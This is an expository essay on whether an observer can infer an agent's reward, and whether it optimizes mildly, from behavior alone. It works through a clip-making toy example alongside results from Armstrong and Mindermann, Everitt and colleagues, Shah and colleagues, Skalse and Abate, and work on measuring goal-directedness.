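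*There are no coherence theorems* challenges the original arguments more directly. It finds that none of the results usually cited states that agents who can't be represented as maximizing expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies. The toy theorem doesn't rely on those results, and its proof involves no trades or adversaries, but it doesn't establish that claim either. It shows which final values are consistent with a policy being optimal, and an inert agent whose outcomes are all equally good loses nothing by staying inert.

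### Who chooses the restriction

Even the rule that only the final state counts can fail to exclude any policy, depending on what the observer includes in the state. Suppose the clip-maker has a counter that it can't reset, and the counter records how many times it has expanded or melted its clips. The final state includes the counter's reading. If a final state's value is minus that reading, pure inertia is the only optimal policy, although nothing but the final state has value.

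The same method can make any deterministic policy optimal. Suppose the state records the whole history, and the value of a final state is minus the number of times the agent departed from the policy. Whatever has happened so far, following the policy from then on adds no departures, so the policy is optimal. The toy theorem's conclusion doesn't apply because the history grows with every step, so the agent can never return to an earlier state.

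Real machines usually leave some record of what they have done, even if only in used wire or worn parts. Somebody therefore has to decide which of these traces the machine's reward could depend on. An engineer who built the reward function may know. An outside observer might treat wear as irrelevant because a goal that depended on it would seem contrived, but this judgment about which goals are likely doesn't come from the machine's behavior.

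What behavior can do is rule out combinations of assumptions. The inert clip-maker shows that at least one of these is false:

- The machine is a maximizer and knows which state it is in.
- It values ten clips and many clips differently at the end.
- Nothing else, including the act of moving, affects its reward.

Suppose an agent stays put when moving would produce more clips. Then it can't be true that the agent maximizes its reward, that its reward increases with the number of clips, and that moving carries no penalty. An observer with independent evidence for any two of these claims can reject the third. Without such evidence, the observer can't tell whether the agent is a mild optimizer, a maximizer with a small penalty for moving, or a maximizer whose reward doesn't depend on clips.

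Behavior that fits a restriction is informative when few policies fit that restriction. Suppose a machine can move freely between ten possible clip counts and heads for the same count from every one of them. Only one in a billion of the possible rules for the last move does that, so the behavior would be good evidence that the machine has a target. It wouldn't show whether the machine is a maximizer, because a satisficer would behave the same way if only that count met its threshold.

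## Why behavior and simplicity do not separate planner from reward

So far, every method for recovering a reward has required the observer to know the planner. But someone who wants to find out how hard a machine optimizes can't assume a planner, because that would assume the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann ask how much an observer can learn when both the planner and the reward are unknown.

### Every reward fits every policy

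Their Theorem 1 has two parts:

- For every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π.
- For every planner p and every policy π that p can return, there is a reward R with p(R) = π.

To prove the first part, let p be the planner that returns π whatever the reward is. The second part only spells out what it means for p to be able to return π. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, but it follows that the clip-maker's policy rules out no rewards, and rules out only the planners that never return "stay".

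Observing what a machine does can leave the probability of each possible reward unchanged. Suppose the clip-maker's reward is "more clips", "exactly ten" or zero, and a planner assigns either "stay" or "expand" to each of these. There are then 2³ = 8 planners and 24 pairs of planner and reward. If all 24 pairs are equally likely at first, seeing the machine stay leaves 12 equally likely pairs, four for each reward, so each reward still has a probability of one third. The probability of the planner that stays under all three rewards doubles, from one eighth to one quarter.

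In general, the probability of a policy given a reward is a sum over planners, P(π|R) = Σ P(π|R, p)P(p), so calculating it requires specifying P(p), the probability of each planner. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of Hume's point that facts about what is don't by themselves imply what ought to be.

The planner also contains the agent's beliefs. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a delivery drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the destination. An observer who assumed the map was correct would conclude that the drone's goal was to leave pizza on the highway.

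### Five explanations for stopping at ten

The table gives five decompositions of the clip-maker's policy, with γ = 0.9. The "capped clips" reward rises with the number of clips up to ten and then stays level, so it is 1 per step in both "ten" and "many". The satisficer has a threshold of 8. The satisficer and the maximizers all consider staying first, but this order matters for the maximizers only if there is a tie.

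| Planner | Reward | Value of staying | Value of expanding | Lost by staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficer | More clips | 10 | 19 | 9 |
| Maximizer | Policy-copying | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Indifferent | Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimizer | Negated policy-copying | −10 | −9 | 1 |
| Maximizer | Capped clips | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The indifferent planner returns "stay" for every reward. The minimizer takes the option with the lowest value, but its reward is the negated policy-copying reward, so it acts exactly as the maximizer of the policy-copying reward does. Armstrong and Mindermann construct the indifferent, policy-copying and negated pairs for any policy. Their version of the policy-copying pair uses a greedy planner, which considers only the next reward.

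Only the satisficer optimizes mildly. The two maximizers optimize fully, the indifferent machine doesn't optimize, and the minimizer optimizes fully for the lowest reward.

The planners would behave differently with other rewards. Given "more clips", a maximizer would expand and the other three kinds of planner would stay. Given "exactly ten", only the minimizer would expand. To distinguish the satisficer from the indifferent planner, we need a reward that makes staying worth less to the satisficer than its threshold, such as 0.5 per step in "ten" and 2 per step in "many". Staying is then worth 5 and expanding 18.5, so the satisficer expands. But the observer sees the machine with only one reward, and doesn't know which reward it is.

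### Extreme behavior can have a mild planner

The same ambiguity affects a machine that expands at once. It could be a maximizer of "more clips", or a satisficer with a threshold of 15, because staying is worth only 10 and expanding is worth 19. It could also be a quantilizer with q = 0.05. If the human operators would expand 5% of the time, that quantilizer expands with probability 0.05/0.05 = 1.

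For any deterministic policy, there is a satisficer that would follow it. Under the policy-copying reward with γ = 0.9, following the policy has a value of 10 from every state, and any other policy has a lower value from at least one state. A satisficer that requires a value of 10 from every state therefore accepts only that policy. It is still a satisficer, because under a reward that allowed a value of 20, it could settle for 10. Similarly, a machine that turns all the wire in a factory into clips may be a satisficer with a very high threshold rather than a maximizer.

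That doesn't make the wire any safer. But neither restraint nor excess proves whether a planner is mild or a maximizer.

### More environments do not help

If a machine is known to maximize its reward, an experimenter can learn a great deal about that reward by changing the environment. This doesn't work when the planner is unknown. We can treat all the test environments as one large environment whose state includes which test is running. The machine's behavior across the tests is then a single policy, so Theorem 1 applies as before. The indifferent planner can still produce this policy, using a longer list of what to do.

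Negation gives a less artificial example. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so the negative of a maximizer is a minimizer, and −p(−R) = p(R) in every environment. Suppose an experimenter assumes a machine is a maximizer, uses lotteries to measure its rewards, and gets 1 for "ten", 0 for "none" and 0.99 for "many". A minimizer with rewards of −1, 0 and −0.99 would have made the same choice in every lottery. More lotteries cannot reveal whether the machine is maximizing a reward for having clips or minimizing a reward for avoiding them.

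Amin and Singh distinguish harmless ambiguity about a reward's scale from ambiguity that observing the agent in well-chosen environments removes. Armstrong and Mindermann add a third kind, ambiguity about the agent's rationality, which they consider worse because observing the agent in more tasks may not remove it.

Even knowing an agent's complete program may not be enough to separate its planner from its reward. Armstrong, in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider flips the switch back. The agent may be rewarded for pressing the first button, with the switch overriding its preference. It may be rewarded for pressing the second, with the switch releasing it from a constraint. Or the switch may change which button is rewarding, in which case the agent is fully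 rational throughout.

Assumptions about the planner also matter for prediction. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive bounds on an agent's behavior in environments where it has not yet been observed. They assume that a model of the world guides the agent's behavior. Even under that assumption, the bounds are a limit on what behavioral data alone can predict.

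### The cost of not knowing the reward

Suppose a helper has to act for the clip-maker without knowing the clip-maker's reward. The helper's regret is how far its result falls short of the best possible, measured by the true reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a lower bound on regret for a closely related problem, in which an agent sees its rewards through a channel that may distort them in any way. In one example, a house robot gets the maximum reward reading whenever it stands in the shower. The robot has no way to tell whether that reading is faulty, or whether the reading for baking cakes is.

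Their theorem states that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent acts for t steps. The proof pairs each true reward R with its mirror image, 1 − R. Some distortion makes the two look identical to the agent, so it behaves the same way in both cases. If it collects G under R, it collects t − G under 1 − R.

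Let M and m be the most and the least that any policy can collect under R. The most that any policy can collect under the mirror image is then t − m. The agent's two regrets are

M − G under R, and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m under the mirror image.

They add up to M − m whatever the agent does, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. Choosing the R with the largest possible M − m gives the theorem.

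For the clip-maker, the mirror image of "exactly ten" gives 0 in "ten" and 1 in "many". Under this mirror image, staying is worth 0 and expanding 9. A maximizer of "exactly ten" and a minimizer of its mirror image would both stay, so the helper can't tell from the machine's behavior which reward is right.

| What the helper does | Regret under "exactly ten" | Regret under the mirror image |
|---|---|---|
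| Stays | 0 | 9 |
| Expands | 9 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin once to decide | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The coin toss halves the worst case, and the theorem shows that nothing can do better. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the bound to people with unknown planners, where a person's irrationality takes the place of the distortion. A reviewer of their NeurIPS submission saw little novelty in this step and advised them to emphasize simplicity more.

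Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their result is not surprising, because allowing every possible distortion removes all connection between what the agent sees and what is true. The result shows what is lost by making no assumptions, but almost everyone makes some. People don't normally consider that a machine might be working as hard as it can to minimize its reward, and the obvious reason is that simpler explanations are available.

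### What a preference for simplicity can do

The standard way to make "simpler" precise is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in a given programming language that outputs an object. A simplicity prior gives an object with complexity K a probability roughly proportional to 2^−K, so each extra bit of complexity halves the probability.

Few objects are simple in this sense. There are fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in 1,000 strings of n bits can be shortened by more than ten bits. But according to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), incompressible data are extremely rare in practice, and a preference for simplicity is enough to learn from simple data.

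This preference works well for predicting what the clip-maker will do. Suppose it has stopped at ten in every batch so far. "Always stop at ten" is a short program. "Stop at ten until batch 738,214, then expand" needs about 20 more bits to store the batch number, which makes it about a million times less probable.

Even for prediction, simplicity does not remove the need for assumptions. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) uses an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam to show that no computable method can learn to predict every computable sequence. Given any computable method, we can build a sequence that defeats it by always choosing a next bit that the method gave a probability of at most one half. Armstrong and Mindermann raise a separate problem by asking whether simplicity can identify an agent's planner and reward even when the observer can predict the agent perfectly.

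### Moving the number ten

We can't use simplicity to decide whether the number ten belongs to the clip-maker's planner or to its reward. Suppose a machine considers a list of options in order, and each option leads to a fixed number of clips. We can describe this machine in two ways.

| | Planner | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficer | Take the first option with a reward of at least 10, or the best option if there is none | Number of clips |
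| Maximizer | Take the first option with the highest reward | Number of clips, or 10 if that is smaller |

The satisficer and the maximizer make the same choice from every possible list. If any options yield ten or more clips, the satisficer takes the first of them, and so does the maximizer, because those options all tie at ten. If no option yields ten, the cap has no effect and both machines take the best option.

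Each description contains the number 10 once. A short program can turn either description into the other by copying the number into the right place. The program is the same length whether the number is 10 or has a million digits, so the complexities of the two descriptions differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the number. Which description is shorter may depend on the programming language. A built-in command for finding a maximum could make the maximizer's description shorter, and one for finding the first acceptable item could do the same for the satisficer's.

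The two machines match exactly only when the outcome of each action is certain. With gambles, they can differ if the satisficer uses the average number of clips and the maximizer's cap applies to each outcome separately. In situations where they match, a simplicity prior gives no principled reason for deciding whether the machine is mild.

Armstrong gives a more general version of this argument. A fixed-length program can move all the complexity of an agent's behavior into its reward, making the agent a perfect maximizer, or move it all into the planner, leaving a reward of zero. Either change makes the combined description of planner and reward at most slightly longer.

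### The degenerate pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair degenerate if it reproduces the policy without a sensible account of what the agent is after. Their Proposition 7 shows that such pairs are always among the simplest. Take the shortest pair (p, R) that produces the policy π, and run p on R to get π. Then wrap π in one of three ways:

- Use the planner that returns π for every reward, with a reward of zero.
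- Use the policy-copying reward for π, with the greedy planner.
- Negate both halves of the policy-copying pair.

Each conversion takes a short piece of code in an ordinary programming language. If none of them adds more than c bits, each degenerate pair is within c bits of the shortest pair that produces π. By the same reasoning, negating both halves of any pair changes its complexity by at most c bits (Proposition 8). So if an observer finds a convincing account of what someone wants, there is an almost equally simple account in which they want the exact opposite. Someone who is good at getting what they want under the first account is bad at it under the second.

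The condition on the language is necessary. Switching languages changes complexities by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which the program "0" produces the intended pair and every other pair requires an extremely long program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages and acknowledge that how to define "reasonable" is an open problem.

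Both propositions are proved given that condition, but they establish less than the paper's title suggests, because two pairs within c bits of each other can still have very different probabilities. If c is 50, the shortest pair could be 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) times as probable as a degenerate one. The NeurIPS reviewer made a related complaint, that the constant in the version Armstrong and Mindermann submitted could be large and needed an upper bound.

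The concern is weaker for negation, which may need only a few extra bits. If the difference were three bits, the prior would favor one sign of the reward by 8 to 1, and which sign it favored could depend on the language. In an exchange titled *it is perfectly valid for programmers to use their own assumptions*, one participant accepts that a pair and its negation are about equally complex as models, but doubts that this is evidence about the complexity of the agent itself. The objection seems fair for someone who can inspect the agent, but an observer who sees only its behavior can compare only models.

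### Is the intended pair longer?

A simplicity prior favors a degenerate pair over the intended one only if the intended pair has a longer description. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it does (Conjecture 9), because a pair that matches human judgments about what is rational is not close to the minimum complexity for a human policy. They don't prove this, and they describe their arguments as mostly qualitative.

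Their main argument concerns bias. A planner and a reward together determine how far each decision falls short of the best one, as the last column of the table of five decompositions shows. The shortfall is always zero for the maximizers and the indifferent machine, but for a human it would be a huge and irregular list. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable decomposition has to include how strong this bias is for each product and each person.

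They also argue that human judgments about rationality depend on who is judging. American and Indian subjects explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. People disagreed about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So choosing one way to split behavior into a planner and a reward seems to require information about the judge as well as the person being judged.

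People have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer preferences from behavior. Economists come closest when they assume that people choose what they prefer, but that implies that anyone who fails at something they could have achieved wanted to fail.

The clip-maker's satisficer may still be as short to describe as any of the alternatives, because its threshold and shortfall are each one number. Conjecture 9 is about people. For simple machines, the problem is more that many different planner-reward pairs have short descriptions.

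Critics of the conjecture reply that the intended pair may be the shortest way to generate human behavior. If people have goals and pursue them imperfectly, the shortest program for their behavior might first compute the goals and then the imperfect plans. A degenerate pair would have to contain that whole program plus a wrapper, so it would be slightly longer, which is consistent with Proposition 7. On this view, the complexity of human bias counts against the intended pair only if it makes the pair more complex than human behavior, which is itself complex.

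We can state this disagreement more exactly. Let B be the list of how far each decision falls short. Anyone who has the pair (p, R) and knows the environment can compute both π and B, so

K(p, R) ≥ K(π, B) − a small constant

The intended pair can therefore be almost as short as the policy only if B adds almost nothing once π is known. The critics think this could be true, while Armstrong and Mindermann think B contains a lot of extra information. The reviewer of the submitted paper also called this step a strong assumption made without justification, but found Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation seemingly convincing.

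The failure to find a simple way to compute B from π is rather weak evidence that none exists, because a derivation could be simple to state without anyone having been able to carry it out. For example, "Find the shortest program for the behavior and see which parts are the planner and the reward" is a short instruction, but no algorithm can find shortest programs in general.

But the critics must also assume that the shortest program has two recognizable halves. A good theory of the brain might have many components, none of them obviously a reward. In a talk, Armstrong shows a diagram of an agent in which knowledge and preferences both feed into action. Without the labels, nothing in the diagram shows which is which. Daniel Filan, another researcher, asked whether "preferences" should have a richer meaning than just anything in an agent's head that affects its decisions. Armstrong agreed,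 but thought this added structure still left far too many possibilities.

### Would the same argument defeat physics?

Critics also argue that this reasoning proves too much, because it would equally imply that simplicity cannot lead physicists to the true laws, and many people believe that in principle it can. Physicists explain history with initial conditions and laws, much as a decomposition explains behavior with a reward and a planner. It is easy to build degenerate theories in physics too. One theory starts with an empty void and has a law that all of history then happens. Another puts the whole of history in the initial conditions and has laws that do nothing. Each is only slightly longer than the shortest ordinary theory, since it can use that theory to write out the history.

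The split between planner and reward matters for counterfactuals, which are questions about what would have happened under different conditions. For example, if the only law is that history happens as it did, then publishing a country's nuclear launch codes would have changed nothing. The split doesn't matter for predicting what will happen, because all the theories give the same history, just as all five decompositions have the clip-maker staying at ten.

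Helping someone is also a counterfactual problem, because the helper has to keep the person's reward and replace their planner with a better one. In the clip-maker's case, a perfect planner would expand under "more clips" or the negated policy-copying reward, stay under the policy-copying reward, and could do either under capped clips or the zero reward. *preferences as an instinctive stance* makes the related point that we attribute preferences to people in this way to satisfy them, not to predict behavior.

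The critics can accept all this and say that physicists need counterfactuals too. A stronger response is that physicists have much more evidence about the split. Laws turn the state of the world at one moment into its state at the next, so a single history contains very many examples of the same laws acting on different states. Physicists can also set up new starting conditions and see what happens. A planner turns a whole reward into a whole policy, and someone observing one agent sees a single output and never the input. This difference explains how simplicity could succeed in physics and fail for preferences, but it doesn't prove that simplicity fails for preferences.

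People do seem to use something like simplicity when they judge one another. Suppose a man says he cares about the poor, but he gives little, gives to ineffective charities, and makes sure that everyone notices. He might care and have several separate biases, or he might want to look generous. Most people would find the second explanation simpler and more likely. But both explanations assume that he is trying to get what he wants. They leave out the possibility that he wants to look mean and always does the opposite of what he intends. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who agree in such judgments must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation.

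### Other ways to measure simplicity

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so the shortest program for someone's behavior might simulate an entire universe until its inhabitants happened to write that behavior down. We could avoid this by penalizing slow programs as well as long ones. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures, one that adds a program's running time to its length and another that adds the logarithm of its running time.

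The indifferent planner does well on both, since it takes about as long to run as the policy itself. The policy-copying pair is slower because the greedy planner checks the reward of every action, and each check runs the policy again. With 1,000 actions, the pair takes about 1,000 times as long. But if the planner can read the reward's source code, it can recognize a policy-copying reward and run the policy just once. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch the proof that this works.

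Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't rule out the degenerate pairs above, because the indifferent planner is paired with the simplest possible reward and the greedy planner is about as simple as a planner can be. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude these pairs. But a pair could still combine the indifferent planner in some states with the greedy planner and policy-copying reward in the others, dividing the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion. Armstrong and Mindermann don't prove that such a mixture is the simplest remaining pair, but they see no reason to think a reasonable pair would be simpler.

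In a discussion of *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, one participant proposes assuming that human values are simple and that people are quite good at fulfilling them. The reply is that favoring simple values leads the observer toward concluding that people have no preferences. Assuming that people are competent doesn't prevent this, since every policy is optimal for a reward function that is zero everywhere.

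Another suggestion, from a commenter on Armstrong's post, is to test rewards against obvious cases. The commenter picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which seems to rule out a reward that favors stabbing. Armstrong replies that excluding any one reward is easy, but that so many wrong rewards are simpler than the right one that excluding them all amounts to writing the right one by hand. The commenter thinks each test excludes far more than one reward. Either way, the test relies on knowing that he wasn't minimizing his reward, since a minimizer with a reward for stabbing would also have made the sandwich.

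A comment on *reward learning summary* suggests a prior against minimizers. It scores each planner by the average reward it earns when its reward function is chosen at random, and treats higher-scoring planners as more likely. Suppose the clip-maker's reward is equally likely to be "more clips" or "exactly ten". A maximizer scores (19 + 10)/2 = 14.5 and a minimizer scores (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5. The satisficer with a threshold of 8 and the indifferent planner stay in both cases and score 10. This prior makes the minimizer unlikely, but it also makes the satisficer less likely than the maximizer before any behavior is observed. When the machine then stops at ten, an observer using this prior will lean toward a maximizer of "exactly ten" because the prior already gave milder planners less weight.

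## What assumptions about the planner buy

The prior against minimizers is a normative assumption, which means it concerns what counts as rational or which rewards are likely and cannot be learned by observing behavior. Any method for inferring a reward needs such an assumption, because every reward fits every policy when the planner is unknown. The choice of assumption can determine whether an observer concludes that an agent is optimizing mildly.

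### A short rule for reading a program

A normative assumption can be much simpler than the reward it helps find. Suppose an engineer has the clip-maker's source code and writes a program to search it for two functions. One is a scoring function, which takes a history and returns a number. The other is a choosing function, which takes the scoring function and a history and returns an action. The program also checks whether the code guarantees that the machine picks every action by running the choosing function on the scoring function. If it finds both functions and the guarantee, it reports the scoring function as the reward and the choosing function as the planner. Otherwise it reports a reward of zero.

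The search program could be a page long even if the machine's code were a million lines long. It can work on a lot of the code that engineers write, but not on all code, because no algorithm can answer such questions for every possible program. On a human brain it would report zero. A rule for people would need to include a lot of psychology, but it would do no harm if it gave nonsense for every other kind of agent.

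With access to the code, the engineer can distinguish machines that behave identically. The satisficer with a threshold of ten clips and the maximizer whose reward is capped at ten make the same choices, but the number ten appears in the satisficer's choosing function and in the maximizer's scoring function.

The rule doesn't always give a single answer. Suppose the satisficer's code counts the clips an option would yield, then converts the count to 1 if it reaches the threshold and 0 if not. The machine takes the first option marked 1, or the first option overall if none is marked 1. If the search program reports the clip count as the reward, the planner is a satisficer. But the program could also report the 1-or-0 mark as the reward, and then the planner is a maximizer, because it takes the first option with the highest reward. Herbert Simon's two-valued scale has the same ambiguity. Similarly,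 if the code picks the option with the lowest number, somebody has to decide whether that number is a cost or a reward that the machine minimizes.

Access to an agent's internals reduces how much people have to assume, but they still have to assume something. In a comment on Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020), Steven Byrnes asks whether a perfect model of the human brain would help. He guesses that it would help only if we also had a function that takes a snapshot of the brain and returns its beliefs, preferences and biases.

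In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, people need to label only a few examples, such as by calling a case of anchoring a bias, for the algorithm to learn roughly what a preference is. It can then use psychology papers and novels as evidence about preferences. Without the labels, those texts are only more behavior to explain, and one of the simplest explanations is that everyone is always rational and writes whatever serves their purposes, as a dishonest politician might.

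In the pessimistic scenario, some biases resemble preferences more than they resemble other biases. Armstrong thinks that anchoring is formally very close to a taste, and that hindsight bias is quite different. A few labels would then help only with cases like the labeled ones, and a smarter algorithm would do no better, because biases and preferences are poorly separated. Another commenter, Sammy Martin, suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of, since many biases affect one more than the other. This could reduce the number of labels needed, but it assumes that whatever stays the same between the two is the preference.

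### Learning the planner along with the reward

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested whether a program could learn a demonstrator's planner from data. Their simulated demonstrators moved around 14 × 14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One demonstrator was optimal. Of the other five, one was short-sighted, one gave in to nearby temptations, one took detours to avoid temptation, one overestimated its risk of slipping, and one underestimated it. Each of the six also had a noisy version, making twelve in all. A neural network served as the planner, and training adjusted the network, the rewards or both until they reproduced the demonstrators' choices.

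Shah and colleagues assumed throughout that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. An agent that minimizes reward can also do this, so they added one of two further assumptions. In one version, they gave the program the rewards behind 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations. The program learned the planner from those and used it to infer the rewards behind the other 1,000. In the other version, they gave it no rewards but assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal. They first trained a network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

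To test an inferred reward, they computed an optimal plan for it and measured how much of the available true reward that plan collected.

| What the program assumed | Share of available reward, averaged over the twelve demonstrators |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| The demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| It plans consistently, and some rewards are known | 89.5% |
| It plans consistently and is close to optimal | 86.4% |
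| It plans consistently | 2.6% |

Accurate predictions of behavior don't show that the inferred reward is right. The program in the bottom row inferred almost worthless rewards but predicted demonstrators' moves best. In grids with the same rewards but new walls, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's moves, compared with 63.6% for the program that assumed near-optimality. Presumably its learned planner captured most of the information about behavior, so the inferred reward captured little.

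The 2019 networks also approximated planning poorly. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact planning method, the share for an optimal demonstrator rose from about 87% to 98.1%. But with a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, the same exact method reached only 8.7%. Better networks should reduce the loss from approximate planning, but they wouldn't supply the assumption missing from the bottom row.

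None of the twelve demonstrators was deliberately mild, so the experiment doesn't show how well either method would recognize a satisficer. The method that assumes near-optimality would probably miss one, because it would tend to infer the reward "exactly ten" for a machine that stops at ten. The method that uses known rewards looks more promising. If engineers know that the machine had the reward "more clips" in some tasks and stopped at ten anyway, the program can learn a satisficing planner from those tasks and apply it elsewhere. But the engineers still have to learn the reward from something other than the machine's behavior.

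A planner's mistakes can even help an observer who knows what they are. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a person can risk passing a hole to reach one of two rewards. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behavior reveals nothing about the rewards, but an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

### Errors that an inferred reward survives

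Any planner that an observer assumes will differ at least slightly from the agent's actual one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which of these errors are harmless. An error is harmless if the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one or, by a stricter test, if it ranks all policies in the same order.

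| Assumed planner | The optimal policies are still right if | The full ranking is still right if |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | the assumption contains no error | almost never, even without an error |
| Boltzmann-rational | the agent tries every action and takes the best ones most often | the agent is Boltzmann-rational at any temperature |
| Soft-optimal | no simple condition is known | the agent is soft-optimal at any temperature |

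The quantilizer that expands 25% of the time fails the Boltzmann condition because it usually stays, even though expanding is its best action under its reward, "more clips". An observer who assumes that it is Boltzmann-rational with λ = 1 wrongly concludes that expanding is worth log 3, or about 1.1, less than staying. If the reward depends only on the state, the observer must also conclude that each step in "ten" is worth 0.12 more than a step in "many". A less mild quantilizer, with q = 0.08, would expand 62.5% of the time, and the same observer would correctly infer that expanding is best.

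An observer who assumes a soft-optimal agent draws the opposite conclusion from the same 25%. By the earlier calculation, each step in "many" is then worth 0.17 more than a step in "ten". The two models differ only in whether the agent values having choices left to make, and that difference reverses the machine's apparent preference.

Reward inference is less robust to errors about the discount factor or the dynamics. Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank all policies alike, to 1. They prove that if the observer has the discount factor even slightly wrong, nothing can guarantee that the inferred reward is less than 0.5 from the true one, and two rewards 0.5 apart are nearly unrelated. The result holds whenever potential shaping doesn't change the planner's behavior, which is true of all three planners in the table, and the agent's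 actions affect where it goes.

Suppose the clip-maker maximizes "exactly ten" with γ = 0.9, and the observer thinks γ = 0.91. The observer might infer a reward of 1 for staying, 911 for expanding and −90 for each step in "many".

| Discount factor | Value of staying | Value of expanding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 (assumed) | 11.1 | 911 − 910 = 1 |
| 0.90 (true) | 10 | 911 − 810 = 101 |

The inferred reward explains the machine's behavior at 0.91, but a helper who maximized it at the true discount factor would expand.

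A small error in the observer's model of the dynamics can do the same when the reward may depend on the next state, because the data don't constrain the reward for any outcome the observer wrongly thinks is impossible.

These are worst cases. "Exactly ten" also fits the behavior at 0.91, and inferring it would do no harm. If the reward can depend only on the state, the reward with 911 in it is excluded, and the conclusion that "ten" is at least as good as "many" holds for any γ above 0. Experiments that Skalse and Abate cite found that bad models of behavior can cause large errors in the inferred reward and that better models reduce them, but the theorems show that this improvement isn't guaranteed. That matters in practice because researchers often choose the discount factor rather arbitrarily.

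Even if an observer assumes the right planner, a small error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred reward. A Boltzmann-rational machine with λ = 1 expands 49.75% of the time if it gains 0.01 by staying and 50.25% of the time if it loses 0.01, so an observer whose estimate is off by half a percentage point could mistake one case for the other. Skalse and Abate prove that every planner that responds continuously to its reward has this weakness, but they note that their proof involves only rewards close to zero, which may be unlikely. However, a soft-optimal agent's behavior depends only on the ratio of reward to temperature, so a high temperature has the same effect as a reward close to zero. Rewards are therefore hardest to infer for the soft-optimal agents that follow them most loosely.

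### Agent or device

Some researchers measure how closely an agent's behavior resembles the pursuit of a goal, without first deciding which goal it has. Such a measure could detect mildness directly if mild agents scored low on it. But it also requires an assumption about the planner, because it compares the agent's behavior with what a goal-directed agent would do.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compute the probability that a system is an agent, which acts for a goal, and not a device, which reacts to its inputs by a fixed rule. Starting from equal odds, the probability is

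P(agent | actions) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

M_agent is the probability of the observed actions averaged over a set of goals, and M_device is their probability averaged over a set of reaction rules. The assumed planner takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. M_agent is also averaged over every ε from 0 to 1.

One test of this used a triangle moving among four colored balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were hundreds of millions to one that it was a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 900 to 1 that it was an agent. It was still classified as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, so an agent doesn't have to be efficient to be recognized as one.

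The result depends heavily on the assumed planner. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward a different one. The device explanation was about a trillion times as likely as the agent explanation if the planner never changed goals, but the agent explanation was hundreds of trillions of times as likely if the planner occasionally switched goals.

We can apply the formula to a clip-maker that has stayed at ten T times in a row. A device that stays with unknown probability x produces this run with probability x^T, which averages to 1/(T + 1) over all values of x. An agent with the goal "exactly ten" stays with probability 1 − ε each time, and (1 − ε)^T also averages to 1/(T + 1). If the goal is "more clips", staying is always an error, and ε^T averages to 1/(T + 1) again. The probability that the clip-maker is an agent is therefore exactly one half, however long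 we watch. The philosopher Daniel Dennett considered the thermostat a borderline case for a similar reason, since the rule "start heating when it is cold" and the goal "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better one can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a given reward than by guessing at random. For a single decision among n actions, the score is

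max over β of E[log π_β(a) − log(1/n)]

Here π_β is the soft-optimal policy for the reward, β is 1/λ, and E averages over the agent's actions. Multiplying the reward by ten doesn't change the score, because a smaller β makes up for it. In the paper's example, a mouse that always goes toward a piece of cheese scores log 2, or 0.69, for the reward of getting cheese. A mouse that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0.

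Suppose the clip-maker chooses once between staying forever and expanding. Under "more clips", our version of "number of clips", staying is worth 10 and expanding is worth 19. A machine that stops at ten still gets the maximum score for this reward, 0.69, because β can be negative. A negative β describes an agent that prefers lower rewards, and when β is very negative, the predicted probability of staying is close to 1. MacDermott and colleagues point out that minimizing a reward scores as high as maximizing it. They suggest one could make the score negative whenever the agent does worse than random choice, which would give this clip-maker −0.69.

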